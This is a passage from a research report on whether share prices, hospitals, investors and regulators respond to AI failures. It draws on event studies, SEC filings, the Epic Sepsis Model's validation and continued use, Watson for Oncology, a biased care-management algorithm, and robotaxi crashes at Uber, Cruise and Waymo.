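Research on cyberattacks is older and larger than research on AI failures, and it gives a reason to be cautious about measured losses in market value. For two decades, event studies generally found that hacked companies lost market value. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, examined 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022 and found average losses similar to those in earlier studies, between 0.74% and 0.89% depending on the method. Once they corrected the standard errors, none of these averages was statistically significant.

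The corrections deal with two ways of overstating how much the data reveal. One problem is that hacked companies resemble each other. Many are technology firms whose shares rise and fall together for reasons a general market benchmark misses, so 48 companies provide less information than 48 independent observations would. The correction divides the t-statistic, which is the average loss relative to its standard error, by a factor that depends on the number of companies, n, and the average correlation between their unexplained returns, r:

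corrected t = t / √(1 + (n − 1) × r)

Maréchal and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.012. Even so, with 48 companies the divisor is √1.564, or about 1.25, so they provide about as much information as 31 independent companies.

The other problem is that bad news makes share prices more volatile. Some companies' shares drop sharply, while others barely move or even rise. A researcher who judges the average return against the volatility of an ordinary week will mistake what is mostly extra noise for a pattern. The correction is to use the spread of returns on the event days instead.

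In one of Maréchal and colleagues' main specifications, with an average loss of 0.84%, the uncorrected t-statistic was 2.58, above the usual threshold of 1.96. Allowing for correlation lowered it to 2.10, and also allowing for the extra volatility lowered it to 1.23, so in this case the volatility adjustment had the larger effect. The uncorrected evidence was also weaker than they suggest in their introduction, where they describe significance well below the 1% level. The uncorrected t-statistics range from 1.86 to 2.58, or roughly the 6% to 1% level.

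The best estimate is still that cyberattacks cause an average loss of a little under 1%, though the data are compatible with either no loss or a considerably larger one. Data breaches stand out, with an average loss of about 1.3%, but Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types of incident, and about one of them would be expected to pass a 10% significance test by chance even if none had an effect. Their figure of 5.2% for health companies has a t-statistic of only 1.6.

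Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali reach the opposite conclusion from a larger sample of 776 attacks on US-listed firms over the same years. They find that companies lost an average of $309 million on the day of the news and $619 million over three days. Dollar averages are hard to interpret because a few very large firms can dominate them. In Maréchal and colleagues' data, the average loss from a data breach was $1.9 billion, but the median was $105 million.

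In the larger study, losses were greater when influential outlets covered the attack, when the attack was severe, and when the company had not suffered one before. This is roughly what we would expect if investors learn from failures, since a first failure would change their view of a company more than a later one.

AI event studies need the same corrections, probably more urgently. Four companies, Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft, account for 238 of the 307 incidents that Chincholikar and Chawla traced to US-listed firms, and their shares often move together. If returns across 120 failures had an average correlation of 0.05, an apparently significant t-statistic of 2.6 would have to be divided by 2.6, leaving 1.

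### What companies tell investors

Investors can mark a company down only for failures they hear about. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) notes that false or incomplete filings can lead to enforcement, private lawsuits or criminal charges. Most large companies now mention AI in these filings. An article in the National Law Review reports that 38% of companies in the S&P 500 index cite reputational harm from AI, making it the most commonly cited AI risk. Their managers evidently think a reputational penalty is possible, but listing a risk takes little effort and can help a company defend itself if shareholders sue later.

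Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether the warnings in company filings match what goes wrong. They used 9,001 incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings by 328 companies. AI models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 categories, and the researchers checked the models' labels against a human coder's. For the 1,901 incidents where a company had filed both before and after, they then looked at whether each filing mentioned that kind of risk.

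For half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the risk in its filing before the incident or in the one after. For 44.5%, it disclosed the risk in both filings, and for 5.2%, only in the later one. These figures overstate disclosure, because a general warning about a category of harm counts as disclosure of any incident in that category.

Companies seldom changed their warnings much after an incident. In 845 incidents, the risk was in the company's filings both before and after. Companies left the relevant passage unchanged after 45% of these incidents, and after another 44% they used new wording that added nothing about that risk. Only 2.7% led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. For example, Tesla named its Full Self-Driving feature in a July 2022 filing after a fatal crash.

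Disclosure was most common for failures that threatened the company itself. Filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Company size also seems to affect disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies of that size, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that large firms' shares fall less.

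The few failures that companies describe tend to involve large costs or legal proceedings. Chincholikar and Chawla found seven incidents out of 307 where a filing mentioned the incident or a direct legal consequence. One was at the property company Zillow, which took charges of about $304 million to close a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. Another was at General Motors, which reported $478 million for restructuring its robotaxi unit, Cruise. None of the 57 incidents involving generative AI errors led to such a disclosure. Zillow's filing does record a decision to abandon a system, but investors relying on such filings would learn of the decision only after the company had made it.

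Jiang and colleagues (2026), cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. A small fall may therefore mean that investors had expected trouble and had already paid less for the shares, so it doesn't show that customers forgave the failure.

### Comparing share prices with sales

Two older studies of product recalls show why it helps to measure customers' behaviour separately from investors' reactions. Jarrell and Peltzman (1985), in *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers*, found that when firms recalled drugs or cars in the United States, their shareholders lost far more than it cost to destroy or repair the defective products. Competitors' shares fell as well. The excess loss looks like a reputational penalty, but it also includes the lawsuits that investors expected. But when Hoffer,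 Pruitt and Reilly (1988) corrected problems in the car recall data and re-examined it, they found little evidence of significant losses.

Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, found that an airline's shares lost about 1% on average after a serious accident. Passenger demand hardly changed after accidents before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and the later data gave only weak evidence of a fall. Crashes get heavy publicity, people know which airline was involved, and passengers on many routes can easily book with a competitor next time. If customers mostly stay under those conditions, a 1% drop in the share price after an AI failure is poor evidence that customers are leaving.

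Customers may leave a firm even when the average share-price reaction is too small to distinguish from noise. Maréchal and colleagues summarise a study by Lending, Minnick and Schorno (2018), which found that after data breaches, banks lost deposits and other companies lost sales. Similar research on AI has barely begun, and Allmendinger and colleagues list linking incidents to fines, lawsuits and stock returns as a task for future research.

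Many AI sellers are also missing from the share-price evidence. Of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues collected, 6,771 involved no company registered with the SEC. OpenAI, which is not in their sample, is linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Share prices are most informative when a listed company depends heavily on the product that failed and researchers can estimate the cost of fines, lawsuits and repairs. Competitors' shares may then be the best clue to what investors expect buyers to do. If those shares rise, investors probably expect customers to switch supplier, which would reward reliability. If they fall, investors may expect buyers to retreat from the whole technology, or regulators to tighten the rules for everyone. Competitors' shares fell after the recalls that Jarrell and Peltzman studied, and fell very slightly among the financial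 firms that Durongkadej and colleagues studied.

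## Do hospitals drop medical AI that performs badly?

Hospitals offer a more direct test than share prices do, because researchers have repeatedly measured the accuracy of one widely used product, the Epic Sepsis Model, and its maker has said how many customers use it. Epic Systems includes the model in its electronic health record, the software where hospital staff keep patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) puts Epic's share of the US inpatient market at 41.3%. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

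### The Michigan study

Epic released the model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone had evaluated it independently, according to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In June 2021, University of Michigan researchers published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, which compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at their own health system. The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. An AUROC of 0.63 means that, given one hospitalisation with sepsis and one without, the model would give the one with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

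Patients had sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. The model missed 1,709 of these (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations. Patients had sepsis in only 843 of the flagged hospitalisations (12%), and in just 183 of those had they not received antibiotics on time. Staff would therefore have had to check about 38 flagged hospitalisations to find one patient whose treatment was late.

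Later tests of the same model mostly produced similar results. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an average AUROC of 0.65, with 0.54 at the worst site and 0.72 at the best. The model used antibiotic orders as one of its inputs, so a high score sometimes reflected only what doctors already suspected. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite a study in which the AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began.

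### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, its spokesperson said that the analysis ignored the tuning a hospital should do before using the model, and that the alert threshold was relatively low. A low threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would give ward doctors and nurses fewer false alarms.

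Choosing a threshold involves a real trade-off, but it can't explain the gap in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients across all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have missed even more sepsis cases. When another critical study appeared two years later, Epic made nearly the opposite complaint, telling Becker's Hospital Review that the researchers had analysed a higher threshold than most of its customers use, which made the alerts less timely.

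Epic had a better argument in its customers' results. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, the company cited a 22% fall in sepsis deaths at Prisma Health and a 7% fall at Yale. Comparing death rates before and after a new alert gives weak evidence, because hospitals that install one usually pay more attention to sepsis overall. Dutta and colleagues note that the added attention can lead staff to detect milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if no additional patient survives. Still, an administrator who trusted such figures had a reason to keep the model.

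### Who kept using it

Epic's own customer counts are the best available evidence of what buyers did. In June 2021, Epic told Fierce Healthcare that 170 customers used the model. It released a second version in 2022. Dutta and colleagues report Epic's figures for May 2025, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports those for August 2025.

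| Date | What Epic counted | Original model | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Customers | 170, representing "hundreds of hospitals" | Not yet released |
| May 2025 | Health care organisations | 125 | 78 |
| August 2025 | Health care organisations | More than 100 | 95, representing 731 hospitals |

The rows are comparable only if "customer" and "organisation" mean roughly the same thing, since one customer may run a single hospital or dozens. If they do, and no organisation is counted under both versions, the total rose from 170 to 203 between 2021 and May 2025. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives a much higher figure, more than half of US hospitals, but that is more than Epic's entire share of the inpatient market even in 2025.

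A 19% rise rules out a mass departure but not a smaller one, since 50 customers could have left while 83 joined. In 2026, STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reported that the model had sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off, though it is unclear how many hospitals did. Epic's record system was also gaining hospitals in these years, so use of the sepsis model might have grown faster without the bad publicity.

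In May 2025, 62% of the organisations were still using the original version, which researchers had criticised. This was nearly four years after the Michigan study and about two and a half years after version 2 came out.

The University of Michigan's health system was the buyer most likely to know about the failure and had the most reason to believe the evidence. It still kept the original model for more than three years, then switched to the same supplier's version 2 in November 2024. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, including Michigan's, and report that all four used the original model for live alerts until they switched to version 2.

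Harris Health, a public system in Houston, turned on the original model across its hospitals in December 2022, 18 months after the Michigan study. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 145,885 emergency department visits from 2023. Counting only alerts within six hours of sepsis, the model caught 14.7% of cases, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. The median warning time was zero minutes. Counting sepsis at any point in the hospital stay raises the share caught to about 41%, but alerts more than six hours before or after sepsis are less useful to an emergency doctor.

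Clinicians seem to have reacted more than administrators did. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Doctors can ignore alerts without asking a committee, so a hospital can still count as a user of a product that its staff have largely abandoned. Hospitals may be more likely to keep a poor product when most staff ignore it, because it does less harm and fewer complaints reach whoever decides on renewal.

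Some hospitals had a defensible reason to discount the Michigan result. A later study of nine hospitals, described on the University of Michigan's site, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Michigan treats many such patients, so a small community hospital could reasonably expect the model to perform better there. In Wong and colleagues' comparison, which used a newer definition of sepsis, the original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems. But a hospital could learn where it fell in that range only by testing the model on its own patients.

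### Did the criticism lead to the new version?

Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began developing version 2 in February 2021 and released it to customers in August. Dutta and colleagues date the release to November 2022. Either way, a project that started in February 2021 can't have been a response to a paper published that June.

The start date comes from Epic, though, and the model's problems were older than the paper. The Michigan data end in October 2019. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how the arrival of COVID-19 in 2020 led to a spike in sepsis alerts. Customers may have complained privately before anyone published. If so, they influenced the product without cancelling, which would be a milder form of market discipline and very hard for outsiders to see.

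The changes also match the criticism closely. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* describes documents in which Epic now recommends that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Version 2 also uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of the illness. Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model, which is plausible because the company began building predictive models in 2014 and the definition appeared in 2016. But Epic released the first model in 2018 with a different definition and changed it only years later.

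Most likely, Epic had already decided to revise the model, and public criticism influenced what it changed or how hard it promoted the result. Epic also replaced a simple regression with a more flexible machine-learning method, which any supplier might have done by 2022. Epic's readmission and end-of-life models could provide a comparison, because Patel and colleagues found that they also did worse in outside tests than Epic had reported. If Epic left those models alone for longer despite similar shortfalls, bad publicity probably sped up the revision of the sepsis model.

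Epic probably wasn't motivated by lost sales of the sepsis model, because it told Becker's Hospital Review in 2021 that it didn't charge for the model. A hospital that turned off the alert would still have paid for Epic's record system. The profit at stake in the earlier skimping condition was therefore close to zero, unless the failure also made customers reconsider the record system.

### How good is the replacement?

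Wong and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 patient encounters, and version 2 did better than the original on every measure at every site. Version 2 had an AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan, 0.85 at Oregon Health & Science University, 0.90 at Emory in Georgia and 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. With both versions set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the encounters version 2 flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

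Most alerts are still false. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. At Michigan, version 2 had a positive predictive value of 13%, almost the same as the 12% in the 2021 study, but it caught 60% of cases instead of 33%. This comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

The 60% figure also excludes patients who already met the sepsis criteria by the end of the first hour. Wong and colleagues left them out because Epic advises against relying on scores from that hour if a blood count isn't available yet. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

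Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, argue that the usual way of evaluating these models overstates their performance. They tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at Tufts Medicine, a group of three hospitals around Boston, with the scores hidden from staff. The usual method gives each patient one score, which is the highest in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis and the highest of the entire stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86 by that method.

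Researchers can pick out those eight hours only because they know when the sepsis began. A doctor who gets an alert doesn't know that. The measure also ignores false alarms on earlier days if the patient later develops sepsis. Tuttle and colleagues therefore also judged the predictions hour by hour, by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and 4% of the alerts were correct, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts to spare their staff. When they simulated an eight-hour mute, Tuttle and colleagues found that the AUROC fell to 0.53, because an early false alarm could silence a later, correct one.

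Version 2 probably performs better for a typical user than the AUROC of 0.62 at Tufts suggests. Tufts tested the model without first training it on local patients, while all four health systems in Wong and colleagues' study had trained it on theirs. Their AUROCs for individual predictions over a four-hour horizon were between 0.75 and 0.86. Even so, only 2% to 4% of their alerts were correct over that horizon, so both studies suggest that false alarms are a heavy burden.

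Hospitals that moved to version 2 got a better product, but they stayed with Epic, whose first version had failed. They did so although Wong and colleagues note that other sepsis models, including one developed at Johns Hopkins, have generally had better reported performance. Mirugwe cites a multisite trial in which the Johns Hopkins model reduced sepsis deaths.

Some buyers have become more careful about installing the model. Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts, ran version 2 silently on 198,494 encounters before considering whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues, who ran the test, found an AUROC of 0.89 under Sepsis-3. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model flagged 21% of all encounters, and about one in nine of those involved sepsis. A silent test like this lets a hospital decide whether its nurses have time to respond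 to the alerts before any patient depends on them.

### What hospitals as a whole did

National figures show no decline in hospitals' use of predictive AI. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analysed an annual survey by the American Hospital Association and found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Among those hospitals, the share that used it to predict inpatients' risks, which includes sepsis alerts, stayed at roughly nine in ten.

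Part of the five-point rise may come from a change in the survey's answer format. The main question stayed the same, but in 2023 hospitals chose from a list that offered machine learning, other predictive models, neither, or don't know. In 2024 they answered yes, no or don't know separately for machine learning and for other predictive models. People tend to say yes more often when a form asks about each item in turn. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%, though Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for differences between hospitals that replied and those that didn't.

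Both surveys also came after 2021, so they can't show whether the Michigan study slowed adoption. But they make a lasting technology response unlikely, as does the spread of newer tools reported in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*.

Hospitals are testing more of their AI models on their own data. The share that had checked the accuracy of all or most of their models this way rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024. The share that had checked at least a few hardly changed, at 80% and 82%, so most of the improvement came from hospitals that were already doing some testing. Among hospitals that belong to larger systems, the share testing all or most models rose from 66% to 76%. Among independent hospitals, it was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

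We would expect more testing if buyers had learned from the sepsis model, and an editorial published with the Michigan study had called for more testing. But other causes are just as plausible. Epic advises hospitals to train version 2 on their own data, so some of the testing may come from the supplier's installation process. The survey also records only whether hospitals tested a model, not whether they ever rejected one as a result.

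### Why the record system matters

In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from the developer of their record system, according to Chang and colleagues. About half used models from other companies, down from 59% the year before. Among hospitals with the leading record system, 90% used some predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest. Hospitals with that system tend to be larger and richer, which explains some of the gap. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* adjusts for such differences and still finds that hospitals with a leading supplier were 20.6 percentage points more likely to use machine learning.

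A hospital that has lost faith in Epic's sepsis model would still need a lot of work and money to switch to a competitor's. A sepsis model needs a constant supply of vital signs and laboratory results, and staff have to see its alerts in the software they already use. Epic's model has both from the start. A competitor's model needs a connection to the record system, a security review, a contract and staff training, and the hospital then has to update the connection whenever either product changes. The hospital also has to pay for the competitor's model, while Epic's is free.

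In *Damn it, they're good*, Wachter, a doctor who uses Epic, quotes an AI administrator at a large health system who would choose an Epic tool rated B over a competitor's rated A−. Wachter says hospitals also value being sure that Epic will still exist in five years. He adds that Epic often announces products 6 to 12 months early, which leads customers to wait. He has an interest in this account because he advises three companies that may compete with Epic, but he also praises Epic and thinks its recent tools are good.

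The same arrangement makes it hard for hospitals to punish Epic by switching suppliers. A hospital would have to replace the software that runs its wards, laboratories and billing, and no sensible administrator would do that because one alert tool performed badly. Wong and colleagues write that they would ideally have tested both versions silently at the same time, but couldn't because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care, so even a temporary pause was apparently too disruptive.

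Epic also gave hospitals a financial reason to have a sepsis model. A 2021 STAT investigation, summarised by Becker's Hospital Review, found that the company had paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms and making other technical upgrades. Epic replied that the programme required a sepsis prediction model, but that hospitals could use a competitor's or their own. If so, hospitals had less reason to choose Epic's model, but a hospital that switched off its only sepsis model and went back to manual checks could still have lost payments.

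The Epic case is therefore a poor guide to what buyers think of bad performance. Hospitals may have thought much less of the model after 2021 but kept it because it was free, already installed and hard to replace.

### Recalls of AI devices

Medical devices that need authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have a formal process for acknowledging failure, the recall. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) found that 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found a slightly higher rate. According to Mirugwe's summary of that study, 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls, mostly for diagnostic errors, and 43% of the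 recalls came within a year of authorisation.

Lee and colleagues link recalls to a lack of clinical validation, meaning evidence that the device works on real patients. Testing that link requires checking whether devices without validation are recalled more often than devices with it. Just counting the recalled devices that lack validation would prove little, since 96.4% of AI devices reached the US market through a route that doesn't require a clinical trial, according to Mirugwe. Even if recall rates differ, some of the difference could come from the kind of device or from how many hospitals use it, because makers discover more faults in products that are used more.

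An FDA recall is evidence that a medical AI product failed, but it doesn't show whether hospitals stopped using it. A recall often means a software correction or a new warning, and the hospital keeps the device. No published study seems to have tracked sales, renewals or use of AI devices after a recall. This would be a promising subject because recalls have public dates and unaffected devices of the same type could serve as a comparison group.

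### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended treatments for cancer patients, lost customers. IBM trained it with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York. STAT reporters Ross and Swetlitz (2017) described a Danish hospital that dropped it after local doctors agreed with its advice in only about 33% of cases. A year later they obtained internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In August 2018, Hernandez and Greenwald reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that more than a dozen partners and clients had halted or cut back cancer projects with Watson. In 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its Watson health business.

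The Danish case is fairly good evidence that poor performance changed a decision, because the hospital compared the product's advice with that of its own doctors and then dropped it. But the product wasn't necessarily wrong where it disagreed with the doctors. Danish oncologists follow different guidelines from those in New York, so the advice may have been sound American practice but of no use in Denmark.

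The largest cancellation is harder to attribute to poor accuracy. MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a separate Watson project and shelved it in 2016, before doctors had used it to treat patients. The University of Texas audit that revealed the cost examined contracts and spending, and expressly did not assess the technology. MD Anderson had also just moved to Epic's record system, which the Watson tool couldn't work with. The record system, which helped keep the sepsis model in use, therefore helped end this project.

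IBM said in 2018 that 230 hospitals worldwide used Watson for Oncology. If the dozen or so departures reported by the *Wall Street Journal* had all come from those 230 hospitals, they would have represented about 5% of customers, though the partners that pulled back included some of the best known.

Several differences from the sepsis model could explain why hospitals found Watson easier to drop. According to Ross and Swetlitz, IBM charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient, so cancelling saved money immediately. Switching away was also easy, because Watson was separate from the hospital's main software and oncologists could go on deciding as before. Watson was also less of a credence good, since oncologists could tell when they disagreed with a recommendation, whereas a nurse who gets no sepsis alert has nothing to disagree with.

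### An algorithm that underestimated Black patients' needs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a commercial product that health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The study used data on 49,618 primary care patients at an academic hospital, of whom 6,079 were Black. The algorithm used each patient's predicted cost of care as a measure of need. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, Black patients received lower scores. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

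The supplier confirmed the bias on its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84% in tests. Press reports identified the supplier as Optum, part of UnitedHealth. Soon after the study appeared, New York State's regulators told UnitedHealth in a letter to stop using the algorithm unless the company could show that it didn't discriminate.

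The buyers' response is much less clear, because there is no public count of how many health systems cancelled, switched to another product or installed a corrected version. The 84% comes from an experiment, so it doesn't show what customers went on to use. The case is good evidence that an outside audit can get a supplier to work on a fix, but it doesn't indicate whether the supplier lost business.

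Buyers had little commercial reason to drop the algorithm, because it predicted costs well and so was valuable to organisations that wanted to control them. The harm fell on patients who probably never knew that a score had ruled them out, and a clinic could detect the bias only by comparing large numbers of patients by race. More hospitals now make that kind of comparison. Chang and colleagues found that 57% of hospitals with predictive AI had checked all or most of their models for bias in 2024, up from 44% a year earlier. Among independent hospitals, the share rose only from 30% to 31%.

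## Do crashes stop the funding and use of self-driving cars?

When a self-driving car hits someone, buyers can see the failure and blame one seller for it. The crash leaves witnesses, video and a police report, and the company's name is usually on the car door. Hospital staff, by contrast, may never find out that a sepsis alert failed to fire.

Several groups decide whether self-driving cars stay on the road. Riders choose between a robotaxi and a human driver, and car owners choose whether to pay for software that steers for them. Parent companies and outside investors fund years of development before collecting any fares. State and federal authorities aren't buyers, but they can close a service that riders and investors still support. A service that shuts down after a crash may therefore have lost its riders, its funding or its permit.

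### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. She was the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a self-driving car. Federal investigators found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that the safety driver was looking at a phone.

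Uber took its test cars off public roads in every city. Eight days later, Arizona's governor barred the company from testing in the state. Uber's cars did not drive themselves on public roads again until December, when the company restarted on a short route in Pittsburgh with two employees in each car.

Uber received outside investment before its self-driving cars returned to the road. In August 2018, Toyota invested $500 million in Uber as part of a plan to develop self-driving cars together, even though it had paused some of its own road tests after the crash. In April 2019, Toyota, the parts maker Denso and SoftBank's Vision Fund agreed to put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit, which they valued at $7.25 billion. These investors knew about the crash and could have invested elsewhere. They may have paid less because of it, but they continued to back both the technology and the supplier.

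In December 2020, Uber traded its self-driving unit for shares in Aurora, a self-driving startup, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. Press reports put the unit's value at about $4 billion, 45% less than 20 months earlier. By then the pandemic was a more urgent problem for Uber than the crash. It had cut ride bookings by about 75% in the second quarter of 2020, while self-driving research was costing Uber roughly half a billion dollars a year.

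Uber's competitor Lyft also sold its self-driving unit, to a Toyota subsidiary in April 2021, although the unit's cars had not killed anyone. Both companies were in the same business and faced the same pandemic, so Uber might well have sold its unit even without the crash.

### Cruise and the dragged pedestrian

Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors (GM), was already carrying paying passengers in San Francisco when it had its worst crash. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. She survived with serious injuries. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars and accused the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

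Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a state commission, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to play a 45-second video and let officials draw their own conclusions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging.

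Axios reported that the law firm Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and found no intent to deceive (*Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, 2024). There are reasons to doubt that conclusion. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm was working for both Cruise and GM, and that its report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits GM's. In November 2024, Cruise also admitted to giving the federal car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a false record to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had already fined it $1.5 million (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024).

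GM withdrew from Cruise in stages. Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it laid off about 900 people, roughly a quarter of its staff. GM then cut Cruise's 2024 budget by about $1 billion. But in June 2024 GM invested another $850 million, and by the end of that summer Cruise was testing again with safety drivers and had agreed to offer rides through Uber.

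GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis on 10 December 2024, 14 months after the crash, having spent more than $10 billion since 2016. It cited the time and money it would need to expand, and growing competition. It kept investing in Cruise's technology, but for driver assistance in ordinary cars.

### What ended Cruise?

Cruise kept operating in San Francisco for three weeks after the crash, so the crash alone did not lead the DMV to suspend its permit. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, and it then ordered the suspension. It may have been reacting to the danger of the dragging as well as to Cruise's failure to disclose it, since dragging an injured person is a worse software failure than hitting someone whom another car has just thrown into the road. But a regulator that relies on companies to report their own crashes has a strong reason to punish an incomplete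 account, so the concealment probably explains much of the suspension's severity. As with the robotaxis in Zhuzhou, the suspension left passengers no chance to show whether they would have kept riding.

Cruise lost about $2.7 billion in 2023, so the two federal fines were trivial for GM, equal to about six and a half hours of those losses. Losses on that scale might have ended the programme even without a crash. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, their joint self-driving company, in October 2022 although it had had no comparable accident, and Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. Uber, Lyft, Ford, Volkswagen and GM all gave up large robotaxi projects between 2020 and 2024, but only Uber and GM had had a notorious crash.

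The crash and Cruise's handling of it probably affected when GM stopped funding Cruise more than whether it did. Cruise lost a year when it had planned to add cities and fares, and by the end of it GM faced large bills, a longer wait for revenue and a stronger competitor. If Cruise had told the DMV everything about the crash on 3 October, it might have kept its permit, but it's hard to say whether GM would still be funding it today.

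### Waymo's failures and growth

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has kept growing despite a long series of failures. In December 2025, it recalled 3,067 cars for a software update because they could pass a stopped school bus with its lights flashing. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents known to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that schools in Austin counted 19 violations and schools in Atlanta six. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, and its recall filing listed no collisions.

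In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Ten days after the collision, Waymo announced that it had raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. The investors had probably agreed to most of the terms beforehand, but the collision did not make them withdraw.

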